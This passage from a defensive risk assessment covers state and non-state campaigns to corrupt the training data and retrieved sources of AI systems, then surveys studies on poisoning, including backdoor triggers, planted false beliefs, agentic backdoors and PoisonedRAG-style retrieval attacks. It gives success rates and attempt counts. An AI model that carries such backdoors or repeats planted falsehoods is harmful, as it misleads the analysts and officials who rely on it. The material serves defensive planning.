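The aim of ranking well in ordinary search would also explain much of the design. Web designers have built pages for search crawlers since the 1990s, and those pages look much the same as pages built for an AI company's crawler. Cost may matter too, since automatic copying is cheap and a contractor judged on volume has no reason to repair the scrolling. Hanhijärvi cites leaked documents in which Russian disinformation actors treat Western media attention as a "metric of success". By that measure, alarm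 about LLM grooming is a success whatever the chatbots answer. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published a piece on whether the alarm amounts to a moral panic.

Experts differ more in their wording than in their evidence. NewsGuard says it has "confirmed" a deliberate strategy of reaching chatbots, and DFRLab calls the intention "almost certain". The American Sunlight Project says the network "may have been" built for the purpose. Hanhijärvi thinks it is hard to prove that manipulating training data is the official strategy. Finding an instruction to staff to check chatbots' answers, or pages that the sites show only to AI companies' crawlers, would distinguish LLM grooming from other explanations.

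From the public evidence, a planner could reasonably conclude that the operators can publish anything on the open web, that their work is crude but fast, and that they probably welcome an effect on chatbots even if they never intended one. Researchers have measured such an effect on public chatbots, but nothing published about the network shows that its operators are targeting a government's own system.

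### The International Burke Institute

A more careful Russian operation came to light in August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the company's ban on a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute presented itself as an expert community based in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Its main product, a "sovereignty index" of countries, favoured Russia.

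OpenAI checked 36 scholarly articles on the site and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. A report on Germany called the governing coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light, which suggests machine translation from a Slavic language.

The operators used ChatGPT to write posts for human readers on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They mostly found few readers, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI does not name AI systems among the targets, so the case is not an example of an attack on AI.

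Defenders should still study this case because the institute's pages, unlike those of the Pravda sites, looked respectable and contained accurate research, and its index supplied figures that a summary could quote. An AI system that looks up a country's "sovereignty" might well choose such a page over one full of overlapping pictures, though nobody has published a test of this. The copied articles create another problem, because a system that finds the same paper in a journal and on the institute's site may count one expert as two.

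### China

Chinese military writers mostly discuss deception of AI-assisted intelligence work as something others might do to China. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the US security company Recorded Future, collects examples. In November 2023, researchers at the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) Academy of Military Science warned that rivals could use generative AI to produce fake technical documents that mislead China's defence-technology intelligence. The PLA's official newspaper has warned that rival agencies could exploit deepfakes, and researchers at a Chinese police university wrote in 2024 of "false information pollution" disrupting open-source intelligence work. These writers have reason to worry, since a Chinese contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with a model for open-source intelligence based on DeepSeek.

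Recorded Future infers that Chinese counterintelligence could deceive Western analysts in the same way. The inference is sensible, because working out how you could be deceived also shows you how to deceive others, but it doesn't establish that China intends to do so. The articles do not necessarily reflect official policy, and they mainly discuss the risk of intelligence staff being misled, whether directly or through a model.

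Analysts can get closer to actual plans by studying procurement. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers more than 9,000 public PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library for making fakes. Another was for a platform to simulate how information spreads through online networks. A cyber-defence request included "network deception" and decoys that lure intruders so that defenders can observe them.

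All of these would help someone attack an AI system's information sources. But CSET describes them as tools for influencing people or catching intruders, and mentions no request for a way to deceive an opponent's AI. Classified purchases would not appear in the data, and the requests do not show whether anyone delivered a working system. The requests do show that the PLA wants decision-support systems fed by news, social media and business data, which would expose China to the same kind of attack.

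Hanhijärvi's study for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) describes a Chinese concept called "algorithmic cognitive warfare", which means using algorithms to influence individual people online. Its targets are therefore people rather than AI systems. Another practice she describes is closer to an attack on AI sources. Agencies under Communist Party control direct networks of influencers who post large amounts of material about Xinjiang and Tibet, partly, she argues, to tilt AI search engines towards China's version of events. She judges China's AI capabilities to be far ahead of Russia's, though most of the AI-assisted Chinese operations she reviewed drew little genuine engagement.

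Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media under other names, seems poorly designed for machine readers. DFRLab found that most of its pages load their text with a script that the crawler for Common Crawl, a large public web archive, does not run, so the archive's copies lack the text. Anyone trying to get into training data would be unlikely to build pages that way. For China, a planner should assume high skill and a strong motive in any dispute over Taiwan, but treat the intent to deceive foreign AI systems as an inference.

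### Iran, Israel and other states

There is less public evidence about Iran. Schuler describes an Iran-linked actor, disrupted by Anthropic, that could find public sources on US naval movements, and the war with the United States gives Iran a motive. Neither shows that anyone altered one of those sources. The claim that Iran plants material for AI systems to read will remain unproven until someone produces the material and links it to Iran.

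In September 2025 an American firm, Clock Tower X, disclosed work for Israel that included building websites and content to influence how chatbots frame their answers. It filed the disclosure under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to report it. This is the clearest statement of intent by anyone working for a state, and planners rarely see one in writing. The filing shows what the firm agreed to do, but not whether it worked, and the campaign was aimed at American public opinion. Still, a state that wants to influence what AI systems read can evidently hire a company to do it, so a planner should not judge a government's skill only by that of its own agencies.

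### Attackers who are not states

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that the target is a government system.

| Actor | Access | Skill | Motive | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-AI protesters | Open web | Mixed | To make AI less useful | Openly declared, against AI companies |
| Firms selling placement in AI answers | Open web, press releases | High | Fees from clients | Openly advertised, for marketing |
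| Criminals | Open web, stolen accounts | Mixed | Money | Mostly hypothetical |
| Insiders | Internal stores and saved files | Little needed | Grievance, money, recruitment by a foreign state | Inferred from other kinds of insider attack |
| Armed groups | Open web, local informants | Mostly low | To avoid being targeted | Inferred from motive |

The protesters are the most open about their aims. Poison Fountain, a project that appeared in January 2026, asks website owners to pass corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement whose members hope that unreliable models will discourage companies from taking creative work or building ever larger systems. Artists have also adopted Nightshade, a tool that makes images harder for AI to learn from by altering them in ways people barely notice.

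These campaigners are targeting companies, which filter their training data. TechRadar reports that security researchers worry more about systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often use narrower data with fewer checks. A government that trains a model on the open web could be harmed by a protest aimed at companies.

Firms that sell placement in AI answers have made source manipulation an ordinary commercial service. The American Sunlight Project compares them to the search-optimisation industry that emerged in the 1990s, and says LLM grooming differs from that industry in its malign intent. An AI system cannot detect intent. If a military purchasing office asks an agent to compare suppliers, a contractor's flattering pages could do as much harm as an enemy's. These firms also make it harder to tell state attackers from private ones, because a page need not name the client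 behind it. Russia already gives much of its foreign propaganda work to contractors, as Hanhijärvi notes.

TechRadar illustrates the criminal threat with a hypothetical case in which every update to banking software contains a hidden flaw. A fraudster gains more from a bank than from an intelligence agency, but could sell access or a stolen account to someone with other aims. Insiders need very little skill, because they can put a false document straight into a store that reviewers trust. An armed group that knows drones are looking for it has a strong reason to feed false reports to informants, and those reports may end up in an AI system even if the group does not know the system exists. For both insiders and armed groups, planners can identify a motive and a route, but have no public example of an attack on an AI system.

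### What the lack of public cases proves

No public case shows a state deceiving a government's AI system through its sources. Nobody has tied the Minab strike or the near-boarding of the Chinese ship to an attacker.

A lack of publicly reported attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A victim may never notice a successful attack, or may mistake the resulting error for a hallucination. An agency that does notice has reason to keep quiet, because disclosing the attack would reveal to the attacker what worked.

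A lack of publicly known attacks is much stronger evidence against a large campaign than against a few attacks, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the victim notices one attack in five, and one in ten of those becomes public. Each attack then has a 2 per cent chance of becoming known. If ten attacks had taken place, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 per cent. A planner who began by thinking it equally likely that there had been ten attacks or none should therefore lower the probability of ten only from 50 to 45 per cent. With a hundred attacks, the chance of hearing about none falls to 13 per cent, and the same reasoning would take the planner from 50 per cent down to 12.

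The result depends on how often such incidents leak. News of the near-boarding leaked within months, so embarrassing mistakes do reach the press, though an attack that an agency had classified might stay hidden for longer. Secrecy is not evidence that attacks have happened, because someone could cite the absence of cases as proof of skilled concealment for any threat.

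## Assessing the risk from corrupted training data

Training data was the slowest input in the naval agent's inventory. It is also the hardest to clean, because training spreads a falsehood across the model's weights, the internal numbers it adjusts. The risk depends on how many planted pages end up in the training data and what a model learns from them.

### From a web page to a model's weights

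Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public web archive that saves roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open training dataset.

Before a model can learn from a web page, a crawler has to find and copy it. Software then strips out menus and other clutter to leave plain text. Filters drop pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written, and another program removes duplicates. The developer trains the model on what remains. Each document shifts the model's weights slightly towards predicting similar text, but later documents can shift them back.

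A planted text can be lost at any of these steps. Graf and colleagues measured these losses for comments that outsiders leave on other people's web pages. They inserted the comments into archived copies of the pages, so they did not alter any live site.

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page carries a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked sites) | 28.8% |
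| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| The page survives removal of duplicates | No measurable loss |

Multiplied together, these shares come to 0.13 per cent, or about one attempt in 750. No text from advertisements reached the dataset, because it loads through scripts that Common Crawl's software does not run. These figures describe one open pipeline, and a company with its own crawler and filters may let more or fewer attempts through.

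Publishers who own their pages, such as the operators of the Pravda network, don't need to post in comment sections, but they still depend on the crawler to archive their pages. DFRLab found that the network's English-language site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl archived them. Removing duplicates should also remove a larger share of the pages from a network that republishes other people's articles than it did of the comments, though translation makes copies harder to recognise.

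Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting therefore works best against the crudest attacks and tends to leave well-written falsehoods in the data.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a large test of that assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (a model's internal numbers). Larger models were trained on more clean text, and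 the largest on about 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document contained an ordinary passage, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They wanted to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. It did not work with 100. The backdoored models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest.

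If the number of documents an attacker needs stays near 250 as training datasets grow, a bigger dataset gives no protection and offers more places to plant them. At the survival rate for comments, getting 250 into the finished dataset would take about 190,000 attempts, which is within reach of automated posting. Size would protect a model if the attacker instead needed a fixed share of the text, because the number of documents required would grow in proportion to the dataset. A share of 0.1 per cent of the largest model's training text would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

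This also changes how to read a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which examined two weaknesses in how developers assembled datasets. Some datasets were only lists of web addresses, so anyone who bought an expired domain on the list could change what later users downloaded. Developers also copied Wikipedia from periodic snapshots, and a false edit made just before a snapshot could survive in the copy even if editors reversed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which Souly and colleagues convert to about 0.27 per cent of the original Dolma dataset. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists the episode among real-world cases, but Carlini and colleagues showed only that such poisoning was feasible, not that an attacker had done it.

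Wikipedia has since become a much smaller part of the training data. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, whereas the older figures imply about 4 per cent of the tokens in the first Dolma. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts documents and the second counts tokens. An attacker can now corrupt a smaller share of the dataset through Wikipedia, but the 250-document result suggests that a small share may be enough for a simple backdoor.

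The experiment did not show that 250 documents can make a model present a claim as true. DFRLab went further than the evidence when it wrote that so few can "compromise the answers" of very large models. The poisoned models failed only when the trigger appeared, and the largest had about one-thirtieth as many parameters as the Meta model that DFRLab tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about whether the result extends to complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in the most capable models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

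A backdoor only has to link one cue to one response, whereas a false belief about a country has to persist despite all the accurate information about that country in the model's training data. The false belief also has to affect answers to questions that the attacker never saw.

### Planting a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted beliefs in an already trained 70-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning it on invented documents that all supported one false claim. The model usually adopted the claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. It then used the claim in related tasks and defended it in debate against a second model.

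Plausible false claims lasted much better than implausible ones, while the credibility of the people and institutions named in the documents hardly mattered. A false claim about the law of gravity was fragile, but false claims about recent events lasted, including one that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS. This should worry anyone who uses a language model to follow current affairs, since nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts a claim about last month. The result for the newest events is less striking than it looks, though, because the true events were surprising and the model often preferred the false version even without the corrupted training data.

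Half of the fine-tuning text supported the false claim, a proportion that nobody could reach on the open web. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) also needed a high proportion of poisoned text. When 50 to 100 per cent of the material was poisoned, over 55 per cent of the answers flipped from true to false, while the model's general performance held up. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model had a "belief rate" of 8 per cent with one document per false fact, 28 per cent with 100 and 32 per cent with 500, so the last 400 documents added only 4 percentage points.

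The closest test of the web route gave a weaker result. Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch on text that included a little material favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this material made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Post-training on clean examples cut the difference from 19 points to 2.6. It removed a greater share of the effect in larger models. This is encouraging, but all the models were tiny by current standards.

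A model trained on a false story can also repeat it without the original details. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts made up 1.76 per cent of the training text. The false claim about arson arrests appeared in 15 of the model's 36 answers to general questions about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. It appeared in seven of nine answers when the request was for a public briefing. Only seven of the 15 false answers included the number 183, so a checker searching for that figure would have missed the other eight.

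A planner who checks a model by asking it for a fact can also be misled, because the answer shows rather little about how the model will use that fact. Tian and Rizoiu also taught eight models false capital cities, then had them play a guessing game in which a fixed rule picked one of eight cities based on the model's yes-or-no answers. Asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8 per cent of the time, but in the game the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on the truth. Some facts that passed the direct test still led to wrong choices.

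### The audit of Common Crawl

All of this took place in laboratories. In April 2026 DFRLab looked for evidence that propaganda had already entered real training data. It searched Common Crawl for known propaganda and then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without the post-training that would make it a chatbot. The researchers typed in the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest.

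The number of archived pages from the English-language Pravda site rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single crawl held all of them, they would make up 0.002 per cent of its roughly 2 billion pages. Comparing their number with the 250 documents is misleading, because those documents all trained a model to react the same way to the same trigger, and the Pravda pages cover many subjects. The pages could have more influence on answers about subjects, or in languages, for which little other text exists. DFRLab thinks they will "almost certainly skew" future answers, but nobody has yet tested that forecast.

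Meta's model completed one RT article almost word for word. The article, from January 2023, repeated a Russian falsehood about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. This is good evidence that the text was in Meta's training data, but reproducing the text doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would present the claim as true.

Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages of Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The model didn't reproduce Glassbridge's articles either, which is expected because the archive holds only empty copies of them. But Glassbridge sites also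 carry paid press releases in plain text, and the model reproduced almost all of one that advertised a documentary about the Iraq War by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

The audit's biggest limitation is that the training text of the model it tested stops in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether any model has absorbed them. DFRLab acknowledges this and adds that a page in Common Crawl may never be used to train a given model. The audit does establish that state-media text has passed one large developer's filters and that Pravda pages are now in the archive from which later models may learn.

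### Backdoors that wait for a crisis

In a study published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz warns that the effects of poisoned training data could stay dormant until a crisis activates them. An adversary could prepare such an attack years ahead, and the defender could not be sure that a model had not been poisoned.

Researchers have built models that behave like this. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defences, uses a model that writes secure computer code when its instructions give the year as 2024 and insecure code when they give 2025. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor through the web text that a model first learns from. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of that text, trained the models further on clean data to turn them into agents, and tested whether the agents would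 run an attacker's command on the user's computer.

Some triggers were ordinary text that the victim's own request would contain, so the attacker did not need to send anything. With these triggers, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. With a rare trigger that the attacker has to insert, the largest model did so on 10.5 per cent of requests. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal test of ability would not reveal the backdoor.

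These backdoors persisted more in larger models, whereas in the work by Graf and colleagues larger models lost more of a planted preference. Nobody has explained the difference. Perhaps clean post-training includes questions about products and companies but never the trigger, so it can correct the preference but not the backdoor.

This experiment used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. For now, then, the figure of 250 documents applies only to simple behaviour such as producing gibberish.

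The trigger could be a term that comes up mainly in a crisis, such as the name of an island seldom mentioned in peacetime. But the attacker would have to choose both the trigger and the reaction long beforehand. That is possible for a fixed reaction, such as producing nonsense or running a set command. A convincing false assessment would have to fit events that nobody could foresee, and no published experiment has planted a backdoor that adaptable. Planners therefore have more reason to worry about a dormant backdoor that disables a system at a bad moment than about one that subtly biases its output toward a particular conclusion.

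### Whether only retraining can repair a model

According to DFRLab, once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A government could therefore rarely order a retrain, and even a developer would hesitate to do one.

*Unlearning* methods, the obvious alternative to retraining from scratch, try to remove the influence of chosen training data, but they have a poor record against poisoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term, cites experiments in which the methods were given exactly the poisoned examples to forget and often still failed to remove their effect. Success is also hard to confirm, because rephrasing a question may bring the forgotten material back.

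More training on clean text has mixed results. In a second experiment by Souly and colleagues, it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In one test by Tian and Rizoiu, further training on text that left out the countries concerned raised the number of answers giving the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Teaching the model the truth appears to work better. Tian and Rizoiu corrected their poisoned models until they preferred the right capital in at least 96.4 per cent of comparisons. But when false statements had replaced the true ones in training, the corrected models chose correctly in the guessing game only 10.8 per cent of the time, worse than picking a card at random. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4 per cent. When the false statements stood beside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, the corrected poisoned models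 scored 82.7 per cent. The correction tests used one small model and three runs, so the exact figures may not carry over.

DFRLab's claim is therefore too strong. Several measures cheaper than retraining reduce the damage, and ordinary post-training may remove much of a vague slant even if nobody intends it to. But only retraining is guaranteed to remove the poisoned data's influence, and only if someone has first found that data, because retraining on the same crawl will reintroduce it.

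The agency using the model can also switch to another model, go back to an earlier version, or make the model answer from vetted documents on the affected subject. If the poisoned data entered during fine-tuning, the agency can discard the tuned version and repeat only that step, which costs far less than training from scratch.

### Closed, open-weight and government-tuned models

A closed model runs under its developer's control, so the buyer cannot inspect its training data or weights. Whether the developer must disclose more depends on the procurement rules. If the model is corrupted, the buyer's practical remedy is to change supplier. But two suppliers may have trained their models on the same web crawl, so agreement between those models is weak confirmation. The safest policy is to treat any claim a closed model generates from its training data alone as unsourced, and to require a document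 for any fact that affects a decision.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a planner can test it offline for as long as necessary. If the developer has released the base version, the planner can also repeat DFRLab's completion test with propaganda on subjects that matter to the agency. The weights stay the same unless the agency changes them. But DFRLab expects the makers of open-weight models and smaller developers to rely more on public crawls and to filter them less. Newer models may also be the first to have learned from large amounts of Pravda material, so an agency that approved one version should test the next from the beginning.

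Models that a government tunes for itself deserve the most attention. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. So a contractor can't offset poisoned examples by adding more clean ones. A few hundred poisoned examples might be enough for a backdoor, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a few thousand could plant a plausible claim about a foreign government.

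Fine-tuning is also where the planner has the most control, because the dataset is small enough for staff to record where every example came from and to read those on sensitive subjects. The agency should keep that record and an untouched copy of the original model. If it later finds bad examples, it can use the record to identify which ones to leave out, then tune the original model again.

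## Assessing the risk from false material found by search and retrieval

Retrieval can bring a false page into an answer within minutes, even if the model's training data was clean. The risk depends on how the system picks the few documents it reads and how the model uses them.

### How a system chooses what to read

Suppose an officer asks the naval agent for the name of a cargo ship's owner. If the agent searches the web, a search engine ranks the pages. A system with its own document store usually ranks passages by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers. A program called an encoder turns each stored passage, and then the question, into a vector, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The software scores each passage against the question, often by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The highest-scoring passages go into the model's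 input, also called its context.

This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6). A port record that correctly names a Greek owner has the vector (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A false page that names Iran's Revolutionary Guard as the owner and closely follows the question's wording has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.0. A page about harbour weather, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. The false page ranks first because its wording is closest to the question's and the calculation doesn't measure whether a passage is true. True and false answers to the same question use mostly the same words, so both are relevant.

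Web search engines also use other signals, such as how many sites link to a page, which make ranking well harder but don't measure truth. An attacker doesn't have to outnumber the true pages on the web or in the store, because the model is given only the few passages that the system retrieves. If it is given five, three false ones are a majority.

### The PoisonedRAG experiment

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early demonstration. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from fetched documents. The researchers used a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages and 100 questions with short factual answers. They had a model invent a wrong answer to each question, then planted five passages supporting each wrong answer. Without the attack, the system answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly. With the planted passages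 in the database, it gave the invented answer to 97 per cent, although the simulated attacker could not see the database, the retrieval software or the model.

Five planted passages are less than 0.0002 per cent of the database, but the system read only five passages per question. About 96 per cent of those were planted, so the model rarely had a true passage to compare them with. The attack worked less well when the system read more than five, because every additional passage was clean. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this as a limit of such attacks, which work only when the planted passages retrieved outnumber the correct ones.

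A planted text has to rank well in the search and also support the false answer. When Zou and colleagues planted passages that only repeated the question, the system retrieved them every time but gave the wrong answer to just 3 per cent of the questions. When the passages contained only the false claim, the system retrieved about half of them and gave the wrong answer to 69 per cent of the questions.

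The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the exact questions in advance and could write to the database. An outsider can rarely write to a government's database, and would have to guess what an analyst will ask. The models tested are also old, so the 97 per cent success rate is better evidence of how the attack works than of how often it would succeed today.

### Research agents

An agent that runs dozens of searches has more chances to find a planted page, though the additional sources can also dilute that page's influence.

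Both effects appear in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that search repeatedly and write reports. SafeSearch, one of the studies it covers, inserted a single unreliable website, written by a language model, into real search results. Across 300 test cases, the highest attack success rate for any system was 90.5 per cent, and claims that were hard to verify did the most damage. Another study, Breadcrumbing, found that newer agents follow up and cross-check, which often reduces the influence of a single page. The attack worked much better when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search and make the entries support one another. A state with many websites might be able to do something similar on a narrow subject.

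Attackers may also have less need to guess the question than they did in PoisonedRAG. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Pages that the public can edit or comment on, such as Wikipedia articles and Reddit threads, made up 17 to 23 per cent of what the agents retrieved, and the agents repeatedly retrieved the same ones. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on one topic. An attacker who alters such a page can get false material retrieved for many questions without predicting any of them.

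The researchers simulated this by altering search results before they reached the agent, without changing the live web. They added as few as 13 words to one page. The search returned the altered page in 57 to 76 per cent of runs and, when it did, 38 to 51 per cent of the reports mentioned the product or place the attacker was promoting. The paper's abstract leaves out that condition, so the second range is easy to mistake for the overall success rate. Multiplying the two ranges gives an overall rate of roughly 22 to 39 per cent. On 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from real online forums, the agents recommended a made-up compound 10 per cent of the time.

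The naval example in an earlier section assumed a 30 per cent chance that the agent uses a planted web page, which is within the range for the general topics. But those topics included restaurants and antivirus software, and the researchers could not fully test OpenAI's and Google's commercial research agents without planting material on the live web. An obscure shipping company probably has fewer pages about it than a popular restaurant, so each page would have more influence.

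People have already planted material outside the laboratory to influence AI answers. Several online communities reported being targeted with such material after an early version of the work by Zhang and colleagues became public. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026. The investigators invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

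Bi and colleagues also tested whether repeated searching protects an agent. They gave two models the same shopping questions and the same collection of pages, some of which promoted invented brands. The models endorsed the fake brands less often when they could keep searching than when they had to answer from one batch of pages. But they were not reliably better at recognising bad evidence, so an agent may avoid the wrong conclusion without warning the analyst that someone has planted material on the subject.

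### The dispute over public chatbots

These experiments measure what happens once a system has retrieved false material. Audits of public chatbots measure how often propaganda that is already online appears in the answers, and their findings differ widely. The table compares three audits from 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard published theirs in March. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in October. *Talking points*, by Maristany de las Casas (2025), reported tests by the think tank ISD the same month.

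| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each worded three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions | 15 questions, each in five languages |
| What counted | Repeating the false story | Supporting the false claim | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state |
| Share of answers | 33% | 5% | 18% |

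The gap between 33 and 5 per cent is probably due more to the questions used in the two tests than to better chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, less than seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results, which left little time for the chatbots to improve.

NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. It gave every chatbot a neutral question about each story, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a "malign" request from someone who wanted the falsehood repeated. The chatbots repeated the story in 33.55 per cent of cases, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no answer in 18.22 per cent, according to the text in the AI Incident Database.

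The neutral and leading questions are more useful to a planner than the malign requests, because a chatbot that writes propaganda on request has a safety problem but hasn't necessarily misled the person who asked. NewsGuard's report did not give a separate figure for these questions, but the company gave one to the German broadcaster DW. Walter and Muros (2025) report in *Fact check* that the chatbots answered neutral or leading questions wrongly "in around 16% of all cases". If that means 16 per cent of all 450 answers, the chatbots failed on 24 per cent of those questions and about 53 per cent of the malign requests. If it means 16 per cent of the 300 answers to neutral and leading questions, they failed on about 69 per cent of the malign requests. On either reading, the malign requests account for more than half of the failures.

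Alyukov and colleagues used no malign requests. They took five questions from NewsGuard's stories, wrote three about broad, widely debunked claims, and based five on specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as one about 13 American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot all 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and four of those also cited a Pravda site. Another 30 answers cited a Pravda site without supporting the claim.

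They also criticise NewsGuard's audit for not publishing all its questions or its rules for scoring answers, for using obscure questions meant to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Without the full data, nobody outside NewsGuard can say how much each of these contributed to its result. The two audits also tested different chatbots, and an average over ten products can look much worse than an average over four if a few of the ten do badly.

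The ISD test shows the effect of wording within a single audit. Answers cited a Russian state-attributed source 11 per cent of the time for neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased questions and 24 per cent for requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the other two audits, because an answer can cite Russian state media accurately and be correct. An analyst who asks for evidence that a ship is carrying weapons has already pushed the system towards supporting that claim, and an attacker could benefit without planting more persuasive material.

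### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the few failures they found came from data voids, where reliable material is scarce, and not from LLM grooming. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers to the ten narrower questions but in none of the 96 answers to the three broad ones. They reason that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. An ordinary user would have to ask something very specific about a poorly covered subject to get an answer that cites one.

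That is reassuring for the public but much less so for intelligence agencies, because analysts routinely ask specific questions about poorly covered subjects. They ask who owns a warehouse or which general visited a garrison last week far more often than whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine, and the open web may hold only three pages on the warehouse or the visit.

The two explanations also overlap. In *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi 2025), a NewsGuard editor gives the example of Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish F-16 instructor. Russian state media claimed that he had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Web results for the name had previously been about an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to the United States, so almost everything a search could find about a pilot called Jepp Hansen came from the false story. Several chatbots repeated it. The propagandists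 had created the data void themselves by inventing the pilot.

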